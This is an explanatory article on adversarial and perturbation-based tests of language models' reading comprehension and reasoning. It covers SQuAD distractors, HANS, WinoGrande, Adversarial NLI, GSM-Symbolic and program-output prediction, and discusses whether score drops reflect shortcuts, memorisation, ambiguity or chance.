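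## Adversarial tests of reading comprehension

Researchers commonly test language models' reading comprehension with question answering and natural language inference. In question answering, the model answers a question about a passage. In natural language inference, it labels the relationship between two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", contradicts "Nobody paid the judge" and is neutral towards "The judge was rich".

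Tiny changes that preserve the correct answer are hard to find in text, so researchers have mostly made adversarial reading tests by writing or selecting new items. Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, contrast these with standard tests, whose items come from the same source as the training items. In an adversarial test, researchers add items they expect to be hard for the finished system. Potts traces the idea from Turing's imitation game and Terry Winograd's 1972 program for understanding English to Hector Levesque, who in 2013 discussed whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person can work out that the hedges are too tall for an animal with such short legs, but a program that answers "no" whenever it finds no evidence would also be right, without that reasoning. Levesque therefore wanted questions that couldn't be answered with "cheap tricks" like this.

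### Adding a distracting sentence

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. Answers are usually graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many words an answer shares with the correct one. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that systems were mostly matching words in the question to words in the paragraph.

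One paragraph says that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading system correctly named Elway. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

To make these sentences, a program altered the question. For example, it turned a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution into one about NBC and foreign distribution. It then combined the altered question and a made-up answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five online workers each corrected the statement's grammar, and three others rejected any version that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the correct answer. The program tried the approved versions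 on the system and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

The table shows average F1 scores for sixteen published systems and for people.

| Paragraph | Systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With one approved sentence, picked at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With whichever approved sentence did most harm | 36.4 | 79.5 |

People's scores in the last row are lower partly because the method counts the worst result from up to five versions, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. When the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely made a mistake, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The systems were over-invariant, like the image networks that gave a digit its old label after it had become a different digit. They treated a sentence about another player in another game as if it answered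 the question.

Jia and Liang also let a program choose any ten words, regardless of grammar, which lowered the four systems' average score to 6.7. But the gibberish was much less effective against systems other than the one it was made for. One system scored 4.8 with its own gibberish and 57.1 with gibberish made for another. With the grammatical sentences, the corresponding scores were 34.3 and 40.3. The gibberish therefore seems to exploit quirks of a single system, while the grammatical sentences exploit a weakness the systems share.

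Training on distracting sentences raised one system's score on altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. The score fell to 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different made-up answers. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the names it had seen in training.

In January 2018 Microsoft and Alibaba each announced a system that had beaten people on SQuAD. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, replied that the test shows machines can "highlight relevant passages in text, not that they understand those passages". Jia and Liang's results suggest that 2017 systems could not reliably even highlight the relevant passage when an irrelevant sentence shared words with the question.

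### Writing items on which a shortcut fails

Jia and Liang inferred what the systems were doing from the sentences that misled them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started instead with three shortcuts that a model might use in natural language inference, and wrote items on which each one gives the wrong answer. They called the collection HANS.

| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is… | Right for | Wrong for |
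|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

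A model could easily learn these shortcuts from MNLI, a standard dataset with 392,702 training items. The first shortcut applies to 2,419 of those items and gives the right answer for 2,158 of them, or 89%.

HANS has 30,000 items, and "entailment" is the correct answer for half of them. A model that relies on the shortcuts should get nearly all of that half right and nearly all of the rest wrong, while a model that guesses at random should get about half of each right. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model from 2018. All four were almost always right when the answer was "entailment", but their accuracy on the other items was mostly below 10%. BERT scored 0% on items that swapped the subject and object, such as the example with the doctors and the lawyer in the table.

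People found HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), so they probably weren't using the shortcuts HANS tests for.

The failures don't show that the models were incapable of the task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items of the same types to the training data, the models did very well on HANS, though one that ignores word order still failed where order matters. When the researchers left some types out of the added items, BERT handled some of those types but scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis. None of the passive sentences in the added items entailed the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut.

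Potts presents this as a general problem with adversarial tests and illustrates it by asking for the next number in the sequence 3, 3, 5, 4. One answer is 4, the number of letters in "five", because the sequence gives the numbers of letters in "one", "two", "three" and "four". Someone who gives another answer has not necessarily reasoned badly, since four numbers can fit more than one rule. Similarly, a model that fails a new test may never have had the data to tell the intended rule from a shortcut. Potts describes a check by Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, who trained models on a few of the new items and tested them again. Some adversarial tests were then no longer difficult, which suggests a gap in the original training data, while others stayed difficult.

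### Discarding the easy items

McCoy's method works only for shortcuts that a researcher has thought of. A program can instead find and remove easy items, whatever makes them easy. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) did this with Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque and colleagues had proposed such pairs as a test of common sense, and experts had written 273 problems. By 2019, language models got about 90% right on a version of this test.

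Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write 77,000 new problems and kept the 53,000 that passed a check by other workers. They used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and had it turn each of the rest into a list of numbers. Their filter then worked as follows:

1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on the lists for 10,000 problems picked at random, and have each one answer the problems it hasn't seen.
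2. For each problem, calculate the share of these answers that are correct.
3. Discard the 500 problems with the highest shares, as long as each share is at least 75%.
4. Repeat until fewer than 500 problems qualify.

This left 12,282 problems. In one discarded problem, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones "because he was very weak". A model can solve it by matching "weak" to the person described negatively. In one that was kept, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school". Neither person sounds better or worse, so a model has to compare the times. People got 94% of the final problems right, and the best models got between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much they had trained. Guessing would give 50%.

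The filter removes easy problems regardless of why they are easy. If RoBERTa had understood some problems, their answers would also have been predictable from its numbers, and the filter would have removed them. The filter also often removed only one sentence of a pair. A model that ignores the changed word gets exactly one sentence right in each complete pair, so it can't score above 50% on complete pairs, but it can on single sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that many of the remaining problems don't meet the definition of a Winograd schema, and reports that a later system reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning".

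In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande problems so that the missing name or noun came at the end. They removed 82 of 1,267 problems because of faults such as bad grammar. All ten models did worse on the reworded problems. The largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%. Gevers and colleagues concluded that the original test overestimates reasoning, and found little sign that memorized problems were the cause. But some of the drop may come from a change in scoring. They scored the original problems by the probability the model gave to the rest of the sentence after each option, and the reworded ones by the probability it gave to the option itself.

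### Writing items until the model errs

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave online workers a short passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would get wrong. The workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then checked each successful item, and a third decided if they disagreed.

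One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

The researchers used BERT in the first of three rounds and groups of RoBERTa models, also trained on items from the earlier rounds, in the other two. Workers' attempts produced a confirmed error 18% of the time in the first round, about 8% in the second and 9% in the third, which also used more varied passages. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa got 73.8% of the first round's test items right, 48.9% of the second's and 44.4% of the third's. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the same model scored about 91% on MNLI.

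Nie and colleagues wanted to avoid a flaw in earlier collections, where a model could often predict the label without the premise. For instance, workers who have to contradict a sentence tend to write "not" or "never". A RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis scored about 60% on MNLI. It scored lower on Adversarial NLI, with 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, but these scores were almost as high as those of the model given the full input. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the items are. The results also mean that the hypotheses still contained some clues and that the full model gained very little from the passages.

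### Whether the selected items are fair

A test made from one model's mistakes is bound to give that model a bad score. BERT got 0% on the first round of Adversarial NLI for this reason alone, so the score doesn't measure how much BERT understood. The problem is worse when researchers use such a test to compare models. Suppose models A and B each get 900 out of 1,000 items right and share 40 mistakes. On a test made from A's 100 mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. On a test made from B's mistakes, the scores are reversed, although the models are equally accurate.

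In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting items that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. This method rewards researchers for building models that make different mistakes rather than fewer. It also removes skills that the current model has mastered, so the test may not detect that a new model lacks one of them. They prefer ordinary tests with more varied items, more reliable labels, enough items to detect small differences, and separate checks for social bias.

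In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a version of the WinoGrande filter to four existing tests, using each of 18 models in turn to identify easy items to remove. Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model dropped several places on tests filtered with that model.

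The filter also tended to keep items that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each MNLI test item, and they agreed less often on the items that survived, especially when the filter used a strong model. One likely reason is that labelling errors make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent failures. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and that a model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. It makes 49 real mistakes and is also marked wrong on the 20 mislabelled items, so 29% of its apparent failures are errors in the test. If the model improves to 99%, it makes about 10 real mistakes, and the share rises to about two thirds. Some items also have no single right label, such as Bowman and Dahl's example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich".

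Several points count against these objections. Nie and colleagues had other people check every test item, and an expert who reviewed 1,500 of them found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. They also used several models in the later rounds, which made it harder for workers to exploit the quirks of any one model. Phang and colleagues also found that the selected items were harder for nearly all models, not only for the one used to select them. They point out that rankings become unstable when most scores are close to chance, and that disputed items can be useful if models have to predict how people's answers divide. They advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models on such a test where possible, and not to judge its difficulty by the score of a model used to make it. Bowman and Dahl accept adversarial contests in which people try to mislead several systems and compare how hard each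 one is to mislead, because these contests don't favour any of the systems.

HANS largely avoids the problem because McCoy and colleagues chose its items to expose a shortcut, without first checking which ones a particular model got wrong. A low score on HANS is therefore evidence that a model uses that shortcut. On Adversarial NLI, a low score shows that a model has trouble with items that misled BERT or RoBERTa, and finding out why takes further work.

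### Removing the words that people need

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by damaging test items so badly that nobody should be able to answer them. For example, removing the nouns from "The judge was paid by the actor" leaves "The was paid by the". Aarne Talman and colleagues showed in 2021 that models trained on MNLI still did well on such items, although people found many of them difficult or impossible. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the test in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) with eight large language models and with older models trained specifically on these tasks.

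They measure how much of its above-chance score a system keeps:

*R* = 100 × (altered accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%. A system that falls from 90% to 73% keeps 100 × (73 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.7 / 56.7, or about 70%, of its above-chance accuracy. An *R* of 100 means that the damage did not change the system's accuracy, and an *R* of 0 means that the system does no better than guessing.

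The table shows the results with nouns removed. The figures for Adversarial NLI are averages over its three rounds.

| System | MNLI, clean accuracy | MNLI, share kept | Adversarial NLI, clean accuracy | Adversarial NLI, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
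| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons first | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Shuffling the words widened the gap. The four models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran themselves (the OLMo models, Qwen and Muse Glimmer) kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 18% on Adversarial NLI.

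Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept nearly as much of its performance on Adversarial NLI as on MNLI. It may be using the remaining words differently, but one model tested on 400 items per task is too little evidence to say that reasoning models in general are exceptions to the pattern.

Models also give one answer more often when items are damaged. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. To correct this, the researchers subtracted each label's average score over all items before picking the highest. DeepSeek's share on MNLI is 49% with the correction and 22% without it. Scores for each label aren't available for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so their figures are uncorrected and may be too low.

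### Memorized items or shortcuts

MNLI has been online for years, so the models may have memorized it and recognised the items despite the damage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this in three ways. They asked Qwen to fill in a missing word, and it succeeded about as often on Adversarial NLI as on MNLI. They measured the probability that two of the models assigned to the rarest words in each item. They also searched a public collection of training data, used for an earlier version of OLMo, for 13-word sequences from the tests. The collection contained premises from 72% of the items in the first round of Adversarial NLI, which draws on Wikipedia, but from only 21% of MNLI items. If familiarity with the text explained the results, Adversarial NLI should have survived the damage better than MNLI.

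They also compared items whose premises were in the training data with items whose premises weren't. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The search would miss reworded copies, and the training data for most of the other models are secret, so the comparison can't rule out memorization.

For a stronger test, the researchers made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen it. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for most of the items, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 without MNLI's best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items paired earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia sentence. Volunteers labelled all the items, and the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended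 label.

| Words left in the new items | Share kept, MNLI style | Share kept, without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns (eight models) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs (seven models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Removing nouns leaves words such as "not" in place, while keeping only nouns and verbs removes them. If models rely on such words, their performance on the MNLI-style items should hold up better when nouns are removed and worse when only nouns and verbs are kept. This happened with every model tested, and memorization can't explain the pattern. However, some of the gaps are small (53% against 49% for DeepSeek without nouns), and the models all saw the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been tested on separate sets. Most items also had a label from only one volunteer, and the hypotheses without clues were longer.

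The clues don't explain everything either. On the new items without these clues, models kept at least 37% of their score, more than any system that answered directly kept on Adversarial NLI. The new items may still contain other shortcuts, such as words shared by the premise and hypothesis, or they may be easier.

### When a stable score counts against a test

A robust model should keep its answer when a change to the text doesn't affect the correct answer. Removing every noun does affect it, because a reader can often no longer tell whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. If a model still gives the original label much more often than chance, something other than the meaning of the two sentences must reveal the label. A high score on the original test may then come partly from the same clues. Any model that takes the test can benefit from this flaw, including one that could understand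 the sentences without it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that all eight language models answered between 93% and 98% of the new items without clues correctly when the text was undamaged, so the models can draw such inferences when the best-known clues are missing. A model that understands the sentences can score high on MNLI, but so can one that doesn't, and the score alone can't show which models needed the clues. The researchers recommend also reporting how well a model does with only the hypothesis, and testing it on items written after its training ended. Researchers take similar precautions with mathematics and code problems.

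A score can stay stable without clues in the wording. The same study tested five of the models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. On the yes/no questions, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance score with no evidence at all. A simple classifier given only the questions did no better on recent ones than always giving the more common answer, so the wording didn't reveal the answers. The models had probably already learned the biology, in which case their scores reflect medical knowledge more than reading comprehension.

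## Altered problems as tests of reasoning

Researchers can test a model's reasoning by taking a problem it solves, changing something in it and giving the model the altered version. For arithmetic problems, puzzles and computer programs, they can calculate the new answer, whereas with a reading test, people usually have to judge whether the change has altered the right answer. A model that relied on memory, or on a shortcut like those in the inference datasets, may fail the altered version.

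Suppose the original problem is "Maya has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many does she have left?"

| What changes | Altered version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Omar has the apples | 7 |
| An irrelevant fact | Three of the apples are green | 7 |
| The numbers | Maya has 14 apples and gives away 6 | 8 |
| A decisive condition | Someone gives Maya 5 more apples | 17 |
| An impossible condition | Maya gives away 15 of her 12 apples | There is no answer |

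A model is over-sensitive if its answer to a word problem changes when Maya is renamed Omar. It is over-invariant if it still gives the original answer, 7, when Maya receives apples instead of giving them away. Changing the numbers tests whether the model can apply the same method to different values.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) makes several of these changes to competition mathematics problems. It also rewords them, adds typing errors, and moves the same mathematics to a new setting. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) gives a scoring rule for such tests, which applies only to problems the model always solves in their original form. The model's solution counts as robust if no kind of change lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as "spurious" if any kind lowers it by 25 or more. One of the changes makes the problem unsolvable, so a "spurious"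 label can mean either that a harmless change lowered the model's accuracy or that the model failed to detect that the problem had become unsolvable.

### New numbers and irrelevant facts

The best-known test of this kind is based on GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times, following rules that kept the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to come out whole. Other versions added clauses that required more calculation, or a statement that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer.

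In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table shows the accuracy of six of the 25 models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant statement |
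|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models were probably imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Training problems rarely contain unnecessary facts, so a model could learn to use every number it finds, a shortcut that explains the kiwi mistake well. But the model would still have to work out what to do with the relevant numbers, and GPT-4o did that about as well with new names and numbers as with the originals. The results with extra clauses are weaker evidence, because those clauses make the problems harder for anyone.

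The researchers also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant statement before giving them the altered one. This should have made it obvious which numbers to use. Some models' scores hardly changed, although a few that were weaker at ordinary arithmetic problems improved a lot.

### Results on later models

These results are for models from 2024, and AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models, including two stronger ones from 2025, on the same 100 problems. A language model wrote the altered versions, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, for example because a number had changed. The scores for altered problems in this table give more weight to larger changes.

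| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected the two stronger models. These sentences differed from the ones Mirzadeh's team used and may have been easier to ignore, but they still lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 21 points.

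Some changes made the problem unanswerable. All four models usually noticed when essential information was missing (92% to 95% of the time). When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. The much weaker Phi-4-mini objected 47% of the time. The instructions asked for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, though the models still objected to missing information. GPT-4o-mini judged all the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and Golsefid recommends checking a sample of such judgements against human judgements.

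Tests of newer models from the second half of 2026 have had mixed results. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant text to questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most half a point at each of four levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.4's fell by 2.1 points when it answered without reasoning first, and otherwise changed by at most 0.6 points. But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. If 30 answers out of 1,000 go from right to wrong and 28 go from wrong to right, the score falls by only 0.2 points. Some answers also change when a model gets the same question twice, so researchers need to measure how often that happens before attributing changes to the added text.

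In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points when the model reasoned before answering, the largest fall among the leading models tested. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic problems. This is hard to reconcile with Golsefid's result for the older o4-mini, whose score didn't fall at all. The two studies may differ in how the errors affected numbers, since Golsefid rejected any version that altered them.

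Some hard tests don't measure the effect of an alteration. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100 on open-ended questions about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Without matching questions about what really happened, it isn't clear how many points the model lost because of the changed fact.

### When a drop may be chance

Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 original problems right and 90 out of 100 altered ones. If the two sets are independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much it would typically vary by luck, is

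√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100) = 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. The fall of 5 points is only about 1.35 times that. A gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would turn up about 18% of the time even if the alterations made no difference.

If each altered problem has a matching original, researchers can use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the model solved one version and failed the other. If the alterations have no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to be a loss (only the original solved) or a gain (only the altered version solved). A drop in score from 95 to 90 could come from five losses and no gains. The probability that five such pairs all go the same way, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The same drop could come from eight losses and three gains, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the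 time.

The advantage of pairing is easier to see with 200 problems. If the original and altered problems are treated as independent samples, a difference as large as a fall from 95% to 90% would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If the researchers can match each problem to its altered version, and find ten that the model solved only in the original form and none that it solved only in the altered form, the probability of so lopsided a split by chance is 0.2%.

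Testing only problems that a model has already solved can also exaggerate the effect of altering them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. If researchers keep the 900 or so that it solves on the first try and ask them again unaltered, its score on them will fall from 100% to about 90%. Golsefid reduced this bias by keeping all the originals and asking each one three times. Reporting only the largest drop from many kinds of alteration also exaggerates the effect, because the largest of several chance differences tends to be big.

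Mirzadeh's team had 5,000 problems with new names and numbers, but only 100 originals, and their statistical test treated the score on the originals as exact. At 96%, a score on 100 problems has a standard error of 2.0 points, so o1-preview's fall from 96.0% to 92.7% could easily be luck. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject some of their assumptions, but concede that the drops are not statistically significant if one accepts them. Scores did fall for most of the 25 models, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easy, every model would seem to decline. When irrelevant statements were added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, which is much harder to attribute to luck. That drop would be about six standard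 errors even with only 100 problems in each set.

### Other reasons for a drop

A drop in score that isn't due to chance may still have little to do with reasoning. GSM8K's problems and answers are public, so a model may have memorised them. In that case the original score overstated the model's ability, and the score on the altered problems is a better measure of it. A model that falls from 95% to 80% for this reason still solves four out of five unfamiliar problems.

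New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Multiplying 23 by 37, for example, is harder than multiplying 20 by 30. Mirzadeh's team kept the new numbers close to the original range, but their problems had somewhat more three-digit answers. To see whether this mattered, they tested two models on plain arithmetic. Both added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so arithmetic mistakes probably explain little of the drop for those two models.

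Ambiguous wording is harder to rule out. One of the altered problems gives the prices of sourdough loaves and muffins, and asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, because donating food doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. But the "if" suggests that the donation matters, and a person might reasonably be unsure what the question was asking. The kiwi problem isn't ambiguous in this way, because small kiwis clearly still count as kiwis.

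A low score can also come from an error in the testing software. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) originally reported that GPT-5.4 answered only 7 of 11 questions about rules and exceptions correctly when set to reason briefly. The paper later withdrew this result because no saved program reproduced it, and a new run with the same setting scored 11 out of 11. The earlier figure most likely came from an error in the test setup.

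### Predicting what a program will do

Programs are well suited to these tests because running one gives the correct answer, even for an unfamiliar input. In CruxEval, a public test, a model must predict the output of a short Python program for a given input. For *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) created ten new inputs for each of 684 programs.

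They also altered the programs without changing what the code does. Some versions swapped the order of operands, turned one kind of loop into another or added code that never runs. Others replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones. The table shows four of the 14 models. The last two columns come from a slightly different set of programs, on which the original scores were similar.

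| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Programs with every output right | Rewritten programs | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9% | 62.9% | 29.7% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the published test, but with new inputs GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points and Gemini lost none. Spiess and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the results on altered programs and found that GPT-5.2's drops were far too large to be chance. They regard getting every output right as a better sign that a model understands a program. GPT-5.2 got all ten new outputs right for more than half of the programs. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have done so for only about 10%,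 so its mistakes were concentrated in certain programs.

A further experiment showed that the drop depended on the instructions GPT-5.2 received. Some new inputs made a program stop with an error, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 14.8% of the time. The original instructions hadn't mentioned errors, and when Spiess and colleagues added a sentence and an example about them, the figure rose to 80.6%. They then added advice about data types and used these longer instructions for the inputs that run normally. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones, so the gap between them disappeared.

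The new inputs therefore can't have been much harder for GPT-5.2. The longer instructions lowered its score by 23 points on the originals but by less than 4 on the new inputs, and part of the smaller drop came from it starting to predict errors that didn't happen. GPT-5.2 may have memorised the published test and recalled the answers only when the instructions, program and input all matched what it had seen, though the study doesn't establish this. The study also used each company's default settings, so the models may not have reasoned for similar lengths of time, and GPT-5.2 might do better if it reasoned for longer. But its 99% score on the originals did not come from a general ability to work out what short programs do.

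### Simple questions asked millions of times

Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, tested models on a task so simple that they should make no mistakes. They asked whether a set of three or four words or numbers contained a given item, such as whether {pear, plum, apple, raspberry} contains "apple". They combined 22 sets with every order of the elements and 2,880 ways of asking, some in English and some in Python. Seven models answered more than 60 million questions in total.

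Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for the smallest model to 99.9% for the best, and four models scored above 99%. The remaining mistakes depended on details that shouldn't matter. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but answered incorrectly when the order was (Hearts, Spades, Clubs). Most models were also more likely to wrongly answer yes when the item was related to the set, for instance when asked whether a set of three suits contained the fourth suit.

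Hergert and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer for every order of a set. The model was inconsistent far more often than it was wrong, which they take as a sign that many sets have particular orders that mislead it. But random mistakes could also produce such a gap, because one mistake makes a whole group of answers inconsistent. A model that is right 99.5% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would be inconsistent on about 11% of groups with 24 orders and 3% of groups with six. Stronger evidence for their interpretation is that the mistakes varied with the wording and with how the words were related.

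The researchers conclude that the models' understanding of sets is "fragmented and convoluted at best", which is harsh for a model that is right more than 99% of the time. The models also had to answer in one word, so they couldn't go through the elements one by one before replying, and some ways of asking produced no mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have a rule nearly right without applying it consistently.

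### Altered stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use stories about mistaken beliefs to test whether children have a theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people think. In one story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A child who passes the test says that the person expects chocolate, even though the child knows the bag contains popcorn.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the dispute over whether language models pass false-belief tests. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, so that a model couldn't have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tests that removed the false belief. If the bag is transparent, for example, a person can see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 often answered as if the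 bag were opaque. Ullman concluded that these models probably did not have a theory of mind.

Kosinski's precaution protects against memorised stories, but a model could still learn that when a story has a misleading label, the answer is whatever the label says. This shortcut would work on all the new stories of that type. Ullman's alteration distinguishes a model that uses the shortcut from one that follows what the person can see.

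A model can also fail the altered story because it doesn't work out what the altered detail implies. Pi and colleagues, whose 2025 study Keller and Eisenmann describe, found that this caused many of the mistakes. When they told models that the person could see inside the transparent bag, the models corrected many of their answers. Those models could represent what the person believed but had missed what the person could see.

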